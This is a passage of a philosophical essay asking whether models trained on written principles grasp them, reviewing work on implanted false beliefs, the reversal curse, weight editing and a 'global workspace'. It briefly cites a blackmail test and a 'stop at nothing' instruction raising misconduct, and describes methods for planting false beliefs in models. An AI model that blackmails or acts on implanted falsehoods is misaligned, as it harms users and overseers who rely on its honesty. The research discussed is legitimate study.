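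If Collins and Thorne are right, the confound is limited to knowledge that someone has written down. The older nurse learned much of what she knows from colleagues on the ward, and if nobody ever wrote it down, pretraining can't have supplied it. Fine-tuning might then teach the model something new, if the developers could get nurses to demonstrate it in writing. But tact may be a poor example of unwritten knowledge. For centuries, novelists have described how people notice each other's distress, whereas few people have written about why gravitational-wave physicists ignore a certain paper.

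### Training from scratch

Researchers could avoid the confound by controlling all the text a model is trained on. Biologists sometimes raise animals without some normal kind of experience to see what develops anyway, a method called controlled rearing. Researchers who study language acquisition have adapted it to language models. They might remove every example of a grammatical construction from a body of text, train a small model from scratch on the rest, and test whether it learns the construction from related ones.

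To apply this to conduct, researchers would train one model on text that contains moral principles but no examples of people following them, and another on text that contains the examples but not the principles. But a model learns what words mean from how people use them. If the first model's text never describes anyone comforting anyone, the model may not understand the word "comfort" in a principle. It would then fail because it didn't understand the principle, and an intellectualist could fairly say that it never learned the proposition. If the researchers left in enough stories for the model to understand the word, those stories would also demonstrate how to comfort someone.

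Experimenters could remove only a narrow part of the training text, such as all passages about condolence. A model that then offered condolences well after reading only principles about them would be a more interesting case than anything in the experiments so far. A Rylean could still say that the model had extended a skill it learned from other kinds of conversation.

The method also produces weak models, because training a large model from scratch is too expensive to repeat for every version of an experiment, and a model trained on little text has limited abilities. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports three stages of research on BabyLM, a benchmark for models trained on a small amount of text. By the end of the third stage, the new training method had raised the overall score from 42.02 to 42.25. The paper also reports that a model can recover its performance on familiar material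 and still be unable to use what it learned on unfamiliar inputs. Such a model probably couldn't advise a manager about a dismissal, no matter what it had been taught about tact.

### Stronger and weaker base models

A cheaper method is to give the same fine-tuning to strong and weak base models. If the fine-tuning teaches the competence, the weak models should gain from it too. If it only brings out what a model learned in pretraining, the strong models should gain a lot and the weak ones little.

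Kundu and colleagues found that grading models with 6.4 to 52 billion weights mostly failed to detect the unwanted traits, but that performance improved suddenly at 175 billion. All the grading models learned from the same set of choices, which the largest pretrained model had made, and they never received the principle itself. The jump therefore shows that larger models learned more from those examples, not that only the largest model understood what "best for humanity" means. The same jump occurred with the detailed principles.

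Model size also matters less than it seemed to in 2023. Bell and colleagues taught models with as few as 7 billion weights to apply principles that were not in their fine-tuning. But those principles came from surveys of what people want from AI systems, so pretraining had probably covered most of them.

The main weakness of this method is that a stronger model is also a better learner. It would gain more whether training taught it something new or reminded it of what it already knew, so a larger gain fits both explanations. Weak models can also fail for irrelevant reasons. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) mentions an experiment in which Constitutional AI damaged a small model, Llama 3-8B, because training on machine-written text made its output deteriorate. A failure like that is no evidence about what the model knew beforehand.

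### An invented custom

The remaining remedy is to teach the model something that can't have been in its pretraining text. Baines and colleagues did this for a set of trading rules by using a fictional ship charter. The following design does it for a custom closer to conduct than those rules.

In the imaginary town of Varrow, anyone who does a neighbour a favour must ask for a small favour in return, so that the neighbour doesn't feel indebted. The one exception is when the neighbour has suffered a loss that day, because asking for anything then would be cruel.

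The researchers make three copies of a base model. They train the first on articles and letters that state and explain the custom, including the exception, but never describe a particular favour. They train the second on an equal amount of conversation in which the assistant plays a resident of Varrow and follows the custom without mentioning it. Whenever the exception applies in these conversations, the loss is a death. They train the third on the same amount of text about Varrow's buildings. They also put the custom in the prompt of a copy with no further training, to check that a model of this strength can follow it when told.

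The test requests should separate the custom from other rules that a model might follow instead:

| A neighbour asks for | The custom | "Ask for nothing if someone has died" | Ordinary politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ladder | Ask a favour | Ask a favour | Ask for nothing |
| A lift, hours after his brother's death | Ask for nothing | Ask for nothing | Ask for nothing |
| A bed, on the day his boat sank | Ask for nothing | Ask a favour | Ask for nothing |
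| A ladder, a year after his brother's death | Ask a favour | Ask for nothing | Ask for nothing |

The following numbers are invented, but results like them are quite possible. The copy trained on explanations asks for a favour in 40 per cent of the simple ladder cases and 38 per cent of the cases where the brother died a year ago. The corresponding figures are 95 and 10 per cent for the copy trained on conversations, 2 and 1 per cent for the copy trained on buildings, and 90 and 88 per cent for the copy with the custom in its prompt.

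The copy trained on buildings almost never asks for a favour, so the other two did not learn this custom in pretraining. The copy trained on explanations has learned the limits of the exception but often doesn't follow the custom at all, rather like Ryle's stupid chess player. The copy trained on conversations follows the custom reliably but has learned the wrong exception. An intellectualist can say that this copy learned a false proposition about Varrow, while a Rylean can say that its practice was too uniform.

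Which copy did better depends on the mix of tests. If the two kinds of ladder case are equally common, the copy trained on conversations is right about 53 per cent of the time and the other about 39 per cent. If three-quarters of the cases mention the old death, the copy trained on conversations falls to about 31 per cent, while the other stays at about 39. A single score for moral competence would hide this dependence, and an experimenter could make either copy score higher without meaning to.

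The design also leaves part of the confound in place. The models already had the concepts of a favour, a loss and a debt. The copy with the custom in its prompt followed it about 90 per cent of the time, so the base model already knew how to follow a custom described in its prompt. If the copy trained on explanations had done equally well, a Rylean could have attributed its success to that existing skill.

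A harder problem is that the custom has to be both new to the model and a matter of acting well. A kind person might guess even the exception in Varrow, so a model could get it right from what it had already learned about grief. The researchers could prevent this by making the exception arbitrary, for example by applying it to neighbours who wear green, but then learning it would not teach the model anything about kindness.

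## Whether a trained-in text is a proposition the model grasps

In the invented figures for Varrow, the copy trained on explanations of the custom asked for a favour in only 40 per cent of the simple cases. This need not trouble an intellectualist, because that copy may never have come to know that people in Varrow ask for favours in return. We can be sure only that it processed sentences saying so.

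A visitor who hears about the custom from a resident understands what he tells her, and may suspect that he is teasing. If she believes him, she can use what he said as a premise and work out that she should think of something to ask for before she offers to carry anyone's shopping. The training program does nothing that obviously corresponds to this. It makes each next word of the text more probable, whether the text is a true report, a joke or a nursery rhyme. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes the related point that even in training with written principles, the training signal is only whether the model's output matches the instruction, which leaves open whether the instruction is right.

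None of this proves that models don't grasp what they are trained on. A system that understood an argument would be better at predicting its next sentence, so training on prediction could produce understanding. Human learning also depends on changes in nerve cells that have no obvious connection to truth. But if a constitution-trained model never grasps the propositions in its texts, its good conduct is no more useful as evidence than its bad conduct, because something other than knowledge of those propositions must have produced the good conduct.

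### Three accounts of believing something

Whether a model grasps a proposition depends partly on what grasping one involves. Schwartz and Drayson list three accounts of what it is to be related to a proposition, as someone is when they believe it. Applied to the belief that bereaved people should set the pace of a conversation, the accounts are:

- **Dispositional:** believing this is being disposed to agree with it, reason from it and doubt claims that conflict with it.
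- **Functional:** believing this is being in a state with the right causes and effects.
- **Representational:** believing this is having an internal representation with the same content.

Philosophers can also combine these accounts. The dispositional account is the easiest to test, since one can ask the model questions, but it may be too permissive. Blockhead, the imaginary machine that retrieves a stored answer to every question, would answer that the principle is true and appear to reason from it. Anyone who doesn't think that Blockhead believes anything must therefore require more for belief than good answers.

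On the functional account, whether a model grasps a proposition depends on how its answers come about. In a person, the belief that bereaved people should set the pace might combine with the belief that this woman is bereaved and cause the thought that she should be allowed to stop talking. A model would need a state that combines with its other states in a similar way. Requiring that perception cause this state would be unfair, since people also get many of their beliefs from reading.

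The representational account needs a further condition, because someone who merely wonders whether the principle is true also represents it. A model might represent the principle as a claim that often appears in hospital leaflets. That would be enough for the model to write leaflets without believing the principle.

### How deeply models believe implanted facts

The most thorough tests of this kind use false claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained language models on documents written as though cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350, or as though gravity followed an inverse cube law. Nobody can *know* a falsehood, so these experiments test belief, which is usually thought to be part of knowledge. The model is unlikely to have believed the false claims already, which removes much of the confound from pretraining.

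For each of 24 facts, the researchers described a world in which it was true, including supporting background and consequences. They generated documents such as textbooks and news articles from the description and trained a model with 70 billion weights on 40,000 of them, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web documents. They compared this with asserting the fact in the model's prompt, using the most convincing of 20 prompts, and with directly editing the weights associated with the fact.

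The direct edits did badly on nearly everything, but the documents and the prompts both changed how models carried out related tasks. A model trained on the cake documents used the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and the false belief also affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. These tasks looked nothing like the documents, which supports the view that models can learn propositions from text, because memorising sentences about cakes would not explain the changes in the code or the estimate.

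To put the models under pressure, the researchers told each one that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The prompted models often gave up the claim, but the document-trained models mostly kept it. In a four-turn debate with another model, the document-trained models defended the claim with details from the invented world. Giving them more time to think also made little difference.

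A person who defended the claim about cakes like this would seem to believe it, but being hard to argue with isn't a very good sign of understanding. The visitor to Varrow could doubt the resident, and a doctor who understands why bereaved people should set the pace can see when the reason doesn't apply, for instance because the woman has to sign a form before her sister's flight leaves. Slocum and colleagues found that models that settled on an answer early in their reasoning rarely changed it. A test of whether a model grasps a moral principle would need to measure whether it gives way to good objections and resists bad ones, which a persistence score doesn't show.

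The gravity model shows that a model can have some of the dispositions that go with a belief and lack others. Doubling the distance between two bodies reduces the force to a quarter under the true law, but to an eighth under an inverse cube law. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, yet it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is a little like a student who uses the formula on the exam sheet but would reject it if asked. On the dispositional account, there may be no simple answer to whether this model believes that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

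Such inconsistency was mostly limited to facts that contradict basic knowledge, and training instilled plausible falsehoods much more firmly. That is encouraging for experiments with constitutions, since advice about grief should be at least as plausible to a model as a wrong baking temperature. But a model is also more likely to have learned a plausible principle already in pretraining. An invented custom like Varrow's is an attempt to make the text both plausible and new to the model.

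Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to separate true statements from false ones by the models' internal activations. For most of the implanted facts, the probe classified the false version as true and the real fact as false. But it often did so for the prompted models too, whose beliefs collapsed under pressure, so passing this test can't be enough for belief. A stricter probe, trained to pick out implanted falsehoods, detected all but the most plausible. The researchers point out that this doesn't prove disbelief, because the probe may have been responding to quirks of the documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text.

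They acknowledge that they tested isolated facts and not normative beliefs. It isn't obvious how far the method would apply to normative beliefs. A model that believes the higher temperature is correct will write it into a recipe, which is evidence of the belief. But a model that tells a widow to hurry up might not believe that bereaved people should set the pace, or might believe it and fail to act on it. Intellectualists and Ryleans would want to know which of these is true.

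### Acting on a fact and citing it

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever fact they put in a marked part of its prompt. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on documents about false facts, using up to ten thousand facts and placing the relevant one before each document. Then they gave the model new false facts and counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source.

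By this measure, the original model believed the new facts 9 per cent of the time on simple questions, compared with 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on ten thousand. The original model often accepted a fact, but its answers almost always stated where the fact had come from.

This difference matters for constitutions. A doctor who says "under the guidelines, I should let you set the pace" is acting on a belief about the guidelines, and may have no opinion about pacing. But a person can cite a source and also believe it. Most people who say that a doctor told them to take a pill with food also believe that they should. The measure is therefore too strict as a test of belief in general, though it suits the researchers' aim of making a model treat the fact like something it had always known.

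They then rewarded the model for acting on facts without citing the prompt, and its scores mostly improved. They warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the training rewarded the same behaviour they used as evidence of belief. They also checked which words the model's activations pointed towards while it answered. Words such as "false" and "mistaken" were common when the original model dealt with a false fact, but not when the trained model did. However, the trained model was easier to argue out of its beliefs than one trained on documents about a single fact.

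Training the model on documents about a single fact also weakened its ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite. A person who learned a wrong baking temperature would not become more likely to believe that orrenite exists. If documents about one proposition also change what a model treats as real, it is harder to attribute a later change in its behavior to its grasp of that proposition.

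### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time* can usually say who directed it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often can't. They fine-tuned models on invented facts like this one, always with the name first, then gave them the description and asked for the name. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the models gave the right name no higher probability than random words.

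People have some trouble with reversals too. Reciting the alphabet backwards is hard, and someone may recognise a film's title but struggle to recall its director. Still, they would normally pick the right name from a list, whereas these models were no more likely to produce the right name than a wrong one.

The reversal curse has lasted longer than many other weaknesses of language models. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024) found that it still appeared after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are so rare that a model sees them in only one order. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that a model trained only on the forward facts will not learn the reverse. Roughly, the two directions use different parts of a table of weights, and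 training on one direction leaves the other's part at zero.

Other kinds of training can fix the behaviour. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary next-word training with methods that hide words anywhere in a sentence and have the model fill them in. The models learned most facts in both directions and some in only one. When asked to reverse the facts about invented celebrities, a model with ordinary training scored near zero, while two models trained to fill in hidden words scored 86 and 45 per cent. These scores fell to zero when the researchers never hid the celebrity's name, so the models had needed practice in producing the name from the description.

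They then looked for signs that a successful model had a single memory of each fact. The activations for a fact and its reverse were no closer together than one would expect if the model had stored them separately. A simple classifier also couldn't reliably tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. The researchers conclude that the models seem to have learned separate entries for a fact and its reverse, though they can't rule out a more complicated connection between the two.

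How this bears on propositions depends on what propositions are. Schwartz and Drayson mention a view on which a proposition is a function from possible worlds to truth values. On this view, "Barrington directed the film" and "The film was directed by Barrington" express the same proposition, because they are true in the same possible worlds. A model that can name the film when given the director, but not the director when given the film, is related to that proposition in some ways and not in others. On views where propositions have ordered parts, the two sentences might express different propositions, and the model might know one of them.

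Intellectualists can use the second kind of view to defend the claim that such a model knows something. That knowledge would be rather thin, though, since the model can't draw one of the simplest conclusions from it. The curse should worry defenders of the functional account more than defenders of the representational account, because two separate representations with the same content might still be enough for the representational account.

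Some reversals are also unfair tests. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". If every widow in a story is tired, a model shouldn't infer that every tired person in the story is a widow.

The reversal curse could matter for principles of conduct, although nobody seems to have tested this directly. A constitution typically goes from a principle to the situations it covers, for example from letting people set the pace to stopping if they look at the door. In conversation, the model has to go the other way, from seeing that a woman is looking at the door to concluding that it should stop. A model trained on text in one order might recite the principle with its examples and still not recall it when one of those examples came up. Ryle made much the same point about the stupid chess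 player. If the order of the text causes the failure, writing some of the documents in the other order might help, and the failure would be better evidence about next-word training than about knowing-how.

Coda-Forno and colleagues note that models can generalise much more flexibly from information in their prompt than from information learned in training. A model may therefore reason well about a principle in its prompt but badly about the same principle when it has to rely on its weights. Reasoning from the weights is the relevant ability in experiments with constitution-trained models.

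### Defining a concept and applying it

To grasp the principle about bereaved people, a model also needs to understand "bereaved". Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that asking a model what a word means can be a misleading test of whether it understands the word. A few questions can test people's understanding because people tend to misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who defines a rhyme scheme well, for example, has usually understood it. The researchers call such questions keystone questions, and found that models can answer them correctly without understanding the concept, a failure they call potemkin understanding. A model might explain a rhyme scheme perfectly and then complete a verse with a word that doesn't rhyme.

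Some of these failures should count for more than others. Plenty of people understand what a sonnet is but couldn't write a decent one, so a bad poem is weak evidence of misunderstanding. Failing to recognise a clear example is stronger evidence. If a model defines "bereaved" as having lost someone close but doesn't apply the word to a man whose brother died yesterday, it is hard to believe that the model has the concept.

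An intellectualist can say that such a model never grasped the principle, since grasping it requires the concept of bereavement. Ryle would say that the model can state the principle but not apply it. If applying a concept well is part of grasping the propositions that contain it, then the intellectualist's knowledge of propositions already includes some of what Ryle called skill. On this view, the stupid chess player doesn't know the maxims. This makes intellectualism easier to defend, but the intellectualist can no longer treat propositional knowledge as something one could get just by reading.

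### Instructions that didn't seem to matter

Webson and Pavlick found an early reason to doubt that models use the meaning of instructions, in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021). They trained models to say whether one sentence followed from another, using more than 30 templates to pose the question. Some templates gave irrelevant or misleading instructions, but with only a few training examples, models often learned just as quickly from these as from sensible ones. The words the models had to answer with mattered more than the meaning of the whole prompt.

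A misleading instruction should hinder someone who understands it. A new clerk learning to check whether one letter contradicts another would learn more slowly if told to check whether the two were on the same subject. The result suggests that those models learned the task from the examples and hardly used the instruction. But the evidence was mixed for models that had been trained to follow instructions and were given no examples.

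More recent models clearly do respond to the meaning of their instructions, so it would be a mistake to generalise the older result to them. Bell and colleagues' models could apply principles they had never practised, and false claims in prompts changed how Slocum and colleagues' models wrote code.

Kutasov and colleagues give an example of a bad instruction that helped because the model responded to its meaning. Telling a model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals made it misbehave more often, but when they placed the same instruction before examples of good behaviour in training, misconduct fell further. A text can therefore improve conduct without the model coming to believe it. The model presumably learned to behave well despite the instruction.

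An experimenter who wants to attribute better conduct to a constitution's content should therefore train another copy of the model on a text with the same vocabulary but different content. The second text could, for instance, tell assistants to keep bereaved people talking for as long as possible. If both texts improved conduct equally, the improvement probably wouldn't be due to the model grasping the principle. Lowet and Kurzeja's control documents, from a handbook about careful work, served a similar purpose but did not reverse any of the principles.

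### Remembering the constitution and acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might memorise Anthropic's constitution without internalising it. They trained experimental models on different mixtures and amounts of documents, and tested how well each recalled facts about the constitution. Models with higher recall also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and did better on the blackmail test. The researchers call the correlation high and take it to show that the models had at least partly internalised the content.

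The correlation between recall and conduct does count against the idea that the documents taught only recitation. But the models were trained on different amounts of text, and more training could have improved recall and conduct separately. Among nursing students who have spent between one week and three years on a ward, those who know more of the guidelines will probably also be kinder to families, but knowing the guidelines may not be what makes them kinder. To test whether recall itself improves conduct, one would need to compare models that were trained on the same amount of text but recalled different amounts of it.

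Two other findings suggest that a model's recall and its conduct can each change without the other. Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning improved factual recall but not scores on the open-ended questions, and that they don't know why. Baines and colleagues' model still recalled its trading charter after a few contrary examples had led it to ignore the charter in most of the conflicts.

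It is also unclear *which* proposition a model learns. Kutasov and colleagues tried documents with different framings, such as that Anthropic wants Claude to be a certain way, that Claude tends to be that way, or that Claude prefers to be that way. A reader could believe all three without believing that it is right to be that way. On the intellectualist analysis, someone who knows how to do something also knows of a way in which *they themselves* could do it. The documents' claims don't quite have that form unless the model takes "Claude" to refer to itself.

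The gap between a model's answers about what Claude thinks and its answers about what "you" think remained even when later training included high-quality responses in line with the constitution. If a model with this gap behaves badly, intellectualists could reasonably say that it lacks the relevant proposition, and they could cite a measured difference instead of an unexplained practical mode of presentation. The measurement is limited because "you" is ambiguous in a question to a chatbot. The answer could be about the character the model is playing, the program underneath, or whoever the previous speaker was addressing.

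### Whether models believe anything

Some people think a language model trained only on text can't understand any of it. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islanders and learns to imitate their messages. An islander then reports that a bear is chasing her and asks what to do with some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with sticks.

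Current models would offer sensible advice about the bear. That is evidence against Bender and Koller's prediction about what text can teach, but they also define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, and on that definition good advice doesn't prove understanding. If they are right, neither copy in the proposed test knows any propositions about tact. An anti-intellectualist might conclude that the tactful copy has knowing-how without knowing-that. The intellectualist will answer that a system that knows no propositions doesn't know *how* to do anything either, and only behaves as if it did.

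Others are willing to attribute some form of knowledge to models. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that they can acquire tacit knowledge in Martin Davies's sense. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapt five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. One requires beliefs to be consistent and the believer to draw their consequences. A model with the reversal curse would do badly by that definition. In a survey of 100 philosophers and computer scientists, the two groups preferred different definitions, so many readers may not accept an experimenter's claim that a model "knows" its constitution.

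### A lower standard for knowing

Intellectualists can reply to most of these doubts by pointing out that they have never said someone who knows a proposition must be able to state it or be conscious of grasping it. If people can know propositions the way Stanley and Krakauer's punch-drunk boxer does, it would be arbitrary to demand that a model define its terms, reverse its sentences and defend its claims in a debate.

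This is a fair point, and it means that a model's failure to state a principle doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge. But the same lower standard has to apply to both copies in the proposed test. The copy trained on demonstrations can't state any principle of tact it has learned, but it might still know one in the way the boxer does. If so, the success of demonstrations is no evidence against intellectualism, and one of the two results that were supposed to distinguish the theories no longer does.

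According to Stanley and Williamson, thinking of a way of acting under a practical mode of presentation involves having certain complex dispositions. If one of these is the disposition to act well when the occasion arises, a model that acts badly lacks the practical grasp by definition. Nothing the model did could then count against their theory, so a model that acted well after being trained on a constitution couldn't count in its favour either.

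The solution is to test grasp without testing the conduct in question. For Varrow, one could ask the copy trained on explanations to find the mistake in a story about a tactless visitor, to say why a neighbour looked embarrassed, or to judge whether a traveller's report about the town is credible. These tasks require the model to reason from the custom but not to ask for a favour. A copy that did them well and then failed to ask for favours would be much more like Ryle's chess player than one that could only recite the custom.

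An example with invented numbers illustrates how much a test of whether the model grasped the text could add. Suppose that a model trained on explanations fails to behave well. If it grasped the text, the probability of this failure was 0.2 under intellectualism and 0.7 under anti-intellectualism. If it didn't, the probability was 0.8 under both. Someone who starts with even odds between the two views and a 0.4 probability that the model grasped the text should lower their probability for intellectualism from 0.5 to about 0.42. If tests had already convinced them that the probability of grasp was 0.9, they should lower it to about 0.27.

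But these figures assume an intellectualist who expects a model that grasps the text to behave well. An intellectualist who thinks that reading rarely gives a practical grasp might put the probability of failure at 0.6 even for a model that passed every test of grasp. If the probability that the model grasps the text is 0.9, the same failure would lower the probability of intellectualism only to about 0.47. Better tests can rule out the explanation that the model didn't understand the text, but an intellectualist can still say that it lacked a practical grasp of it.

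## Looking inside the model for tacit principles

An intellectualist can explain the success of an example-trained model by saying that it tacitly learned the principle its developers left out. The model's behaviour can't confirm this, because a model that had memorised good replies to many kinds of message might behave the same way. But researchers can inspect and alter a language model's internals in far more detail than they can a nurse's brain. To know what to look for, they need an account of how holding a principle tacitly differs from only behaving as if one held it.

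### A language of a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans offered such an account in 1981, using an imaginary language with ten names and ten predicates. Any name can go with any predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If one name stands for John and one predicate means "is bald", the sentence that combines them means that John is bald.

One speaker might understand this language through 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence. Another might have only 20, one for each name and predicate, along with a way of combining them. The two would agree about what every sentence means, but they would differ in how they learn and how damage affects them. If an injury destroys the second speaker's grasp of John's name, she loses all ten sentences about John. The first speaker could lose one of those sentences and keep the other nine. For Evans, tacitly knowing what each name and predicate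 means consists in having the 20 dispositions. Wright (1986) explains in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?* that, on this view, a satisfactory theory of what a speaker understands has to fit the causal structure of the physical states behind those dispositions.

### Ten promises and ten excuses

A moral version could use ten kinds of promise, such as promises to repay a loan or keep a secret, and ten kinds of excuse for breaking one, such as illness or forgetting. In this simplified morality, the kind of promise determines how to put things right, and the kind of excuse determines how much apology is due. For example, someone who was too ill to repay a loan on time should repay it and explain, while someone who forgot should repay it and apologise properly.

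Three learners give the same advice in all 100 cases, always mentioning the remedy before the apology. The table shows how they would differ later, assuming each event affects only the disposition responsible.

| Event | 100 separate dispositions | 20 shared dispositions, with the order built into each excuse | 20 shared dispositions and one general rule about order |
|---|---|---|---|
| An injury destroys one disposition about an excuse or, for the first learner, about a single case | Loses 1 response | Loses 10 | Loses 10 |
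| A teacher shows how a new excuse works with one promise | Can use it with 1 promise | Can use it with 10 | Can use it with 10 |
| A teacher corrects one response by putting the apology first | Changes 1 response | Changes 10 | Changes 100 |

The last row follows a suggestion by Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account. He thought that how speakers revise their understanding could distinguish between theories that make the same predictions about loss of understanding. Here, revision distinguishes a learner with one general principle about order from a learner with ten narrower habits.

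The value of a real excuse can depend on which promise was broken. Tiredness may excuse missing a party but not leaving a child at the school gate. If every promise changed the value of every excuse in its own way, the cases would have little in common, and even a good moral learner might look more like the memoriser.

### Damage can mislead

Davies also invented a case in which the pattern of loss points to the wrong conclusion. A speaker has memorised the meanings of all 100 sentences separately and stores them in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that need nutrients. If the supply fails along one row, the speaker loses ten related sentences at once, as if they had lost a single name. But the supply of nutrients has nothing to do with what the sentences mean. Davies concluded that the shared cause has to be sensitive to the information it helps the speaker use, which is why he turned to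 revision. The blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) expresses doubt that this is enough, because someone might invent a similar story about revision.

If researchers delete a component and the model's advice gets worse in all ten cases of illness, the component may only have helped the model process medical words. Researchers would learn more by changing what the component represents, so that illness counts as forgetting, and checking whether all ten explanations turn into proper apologies.

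### Davies's conditions and Budding's reply

In 1990, Davies asked whether neural networks could have tacit knowledge of rules. He wanted a notion stronger than merely fitting a rule but weaker than having the rule written down inside, as Fodor's shoe-tier did. Budding sets out his three conditions:

- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs represent something.
- Causal systematicity: when several steps from input to output share a pattern of meaning, a common mechanism inside the system produces them.
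- Syntactic structure: inputs with the relevant meaning in common also share a property that determines which mechanism processes them.

Davies uses "syntactic" to mean a physical property of the input that affects its processing, not a grammatical one. The learner who memorised 100 responses meets the condition about representation but lacks a common mechanism.

Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail the condition of syntactic structure. These networks represent "coffee" by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the inputs about coffee share no property, nothing ensures that the same mechanism handles them all.

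Budding replies that the inputs don't need an identical property. The model only needs to represent inputs with similar meanings by nearby points in a space of many dimensions, since nearby points tend to receive similar processing. This reply seems reasonable, and Davies's objection may be even weaker for a repeated word, because a language model's first layer represents little more than which token it is reading. But a message can describe a broken promise without using the word "promise", for example by saying "I told her I'd be there". The model then has to detect the promise before any shared mechanism can process it.

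### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding's main evidence is a 2022 study of GPT-J, an early language model, by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They corrupted the model's activations until it stopped giving the right answer to a factual prompt, such as one about the Eiffel Tower's location. Then they restored the activations bit by bit to see which ones brought the answer back. Activations in certain modules in the middle layers were among those that did.

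Meng and colleagues then edited the weights of one such module to associate the Eiffel Tower with another city. The change mostly carried over to reworded prompts and mostly left unrelated facts alone. When the new city was Berlin, the model's output described someone passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. If the model had stored each sentence separately, only its answer to the targeted prompt should have changed.

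Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary, and "preliminary" seems the better word. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits in other places worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show that the researchers found where the model stored the fact. The same units can also be involved in unrelated processes, and the edits sometimes affected other facts. Direct edits also did badly in Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief.

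Facts about towers also differ from principles of conduct in how much their instances vary. Rewordings of one fact resemble ten ways of saying that John is bald more than ten different sentences about John. A principle about excuses has to cover cases with much less in common, such as loans, secrets and children waiting at school.

### Testing for a shared cause

To apply the test to promises, researchers would train a copy of a model on conversations that show the right responses but never state the principles. They would look for a component that represents illness as an excuse, using only five of the ten kinds of promise. Then they would alter that component so that illness counted as forgetting, and test the model on the other five kinds and on the 90 cases with other excuses.

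If the altered model now recommended a proper apology in nine of the ten cases of illness, and changed its advice in only two of the other 90, that would be good evidence of a shared cause. If only the five cases used in the search changed, the researchers would have found either five separate responses or a component that handles something specific to those cases.

Researchers should also try the alteration on the model before fine-tuning, since the shared cause could date from pretraining. They could then try it on a copy trained on a constitution. That copy and the one trained by practice began with the same weights, so a component may still do the same job in both. If the alteration changed the same ten responses in both copies, that would suggest that reading and practice led to the same mechanism.

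A single mechanism can produce many correct answers and still be the wrong one. Budding mentions an image classifier that appeared to recognise horses but was responding to a watermark on the horse photographs. Similarly, a model might be gentle with widows because a single component responds to the word "funeral". To test for this, the experimenters would need cases where only the word or only the need for gentleness is present, as happened in Varrow when a neighbour's boat sank.

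Liu and colleagues predicted how training a model on one value affects its other values, which suggests that models have some common structure for values. But a successful prediction doesn't establish that this structure causes the models' conduct. To establish that, someone would have to change the structure and see whether the conduct changes.

### Representations a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did change such representations in an experiment reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wanted to find the part of a model's processing that the model can put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this part to a person's deliberate plan about where to go shopping, and the rest to the unnoticed adjustments that keep the person upright.

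Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in a model's activations would affect what it said, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effect over 1,000 texts, to separate what the model is generally ready to say from what it is about to say in one context. In simplified form:

> J = the average of ∂(activations at the last layer) / ∂(activations at this layer)
>
> Word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

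Here h is the model's activations at some point, norm rescales the result, W converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The tokens with the highest scores roughly describe what the model is ready to produce text about. The researchers call the corresponding part of the model's activations the J-space.

Researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly just before the model answered. When they replaced the model's representation of soccer with that of rugby, it answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representations of concepts into a part inside the J-space, which typically made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder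 did so in 5 per cent.

This is a possible way to tell explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. If the gentle replies of a model trained on examples share a cause in the J-space, the model is ready to put something about that cause into words. If the shared cause lies elsewhere, it looks more like a tacit principle.

In another experiment, the model read a passage set in the past and was asked either to continue it or to say when the events took place. It continued the passage in the right tense, but "past" appeared among its high-scoring words only when the question was about time. So the tense can guide the model's writing without the model being ready to name it, a little like Ginet's person who opens a door without thinking about the knob. But the model could name the tense when asked, so a principle's absence from the J-space during one conversation doesn't show that the model is unable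 to state it, and researchers would also have to ask the model about it.

### Training a model to reflect

Gurnee and colleagues then applied these ideas by training a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They did not train the ethical conduct itself, but the model afterwards behaved better in the same situations even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in its J-space, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the new representations.

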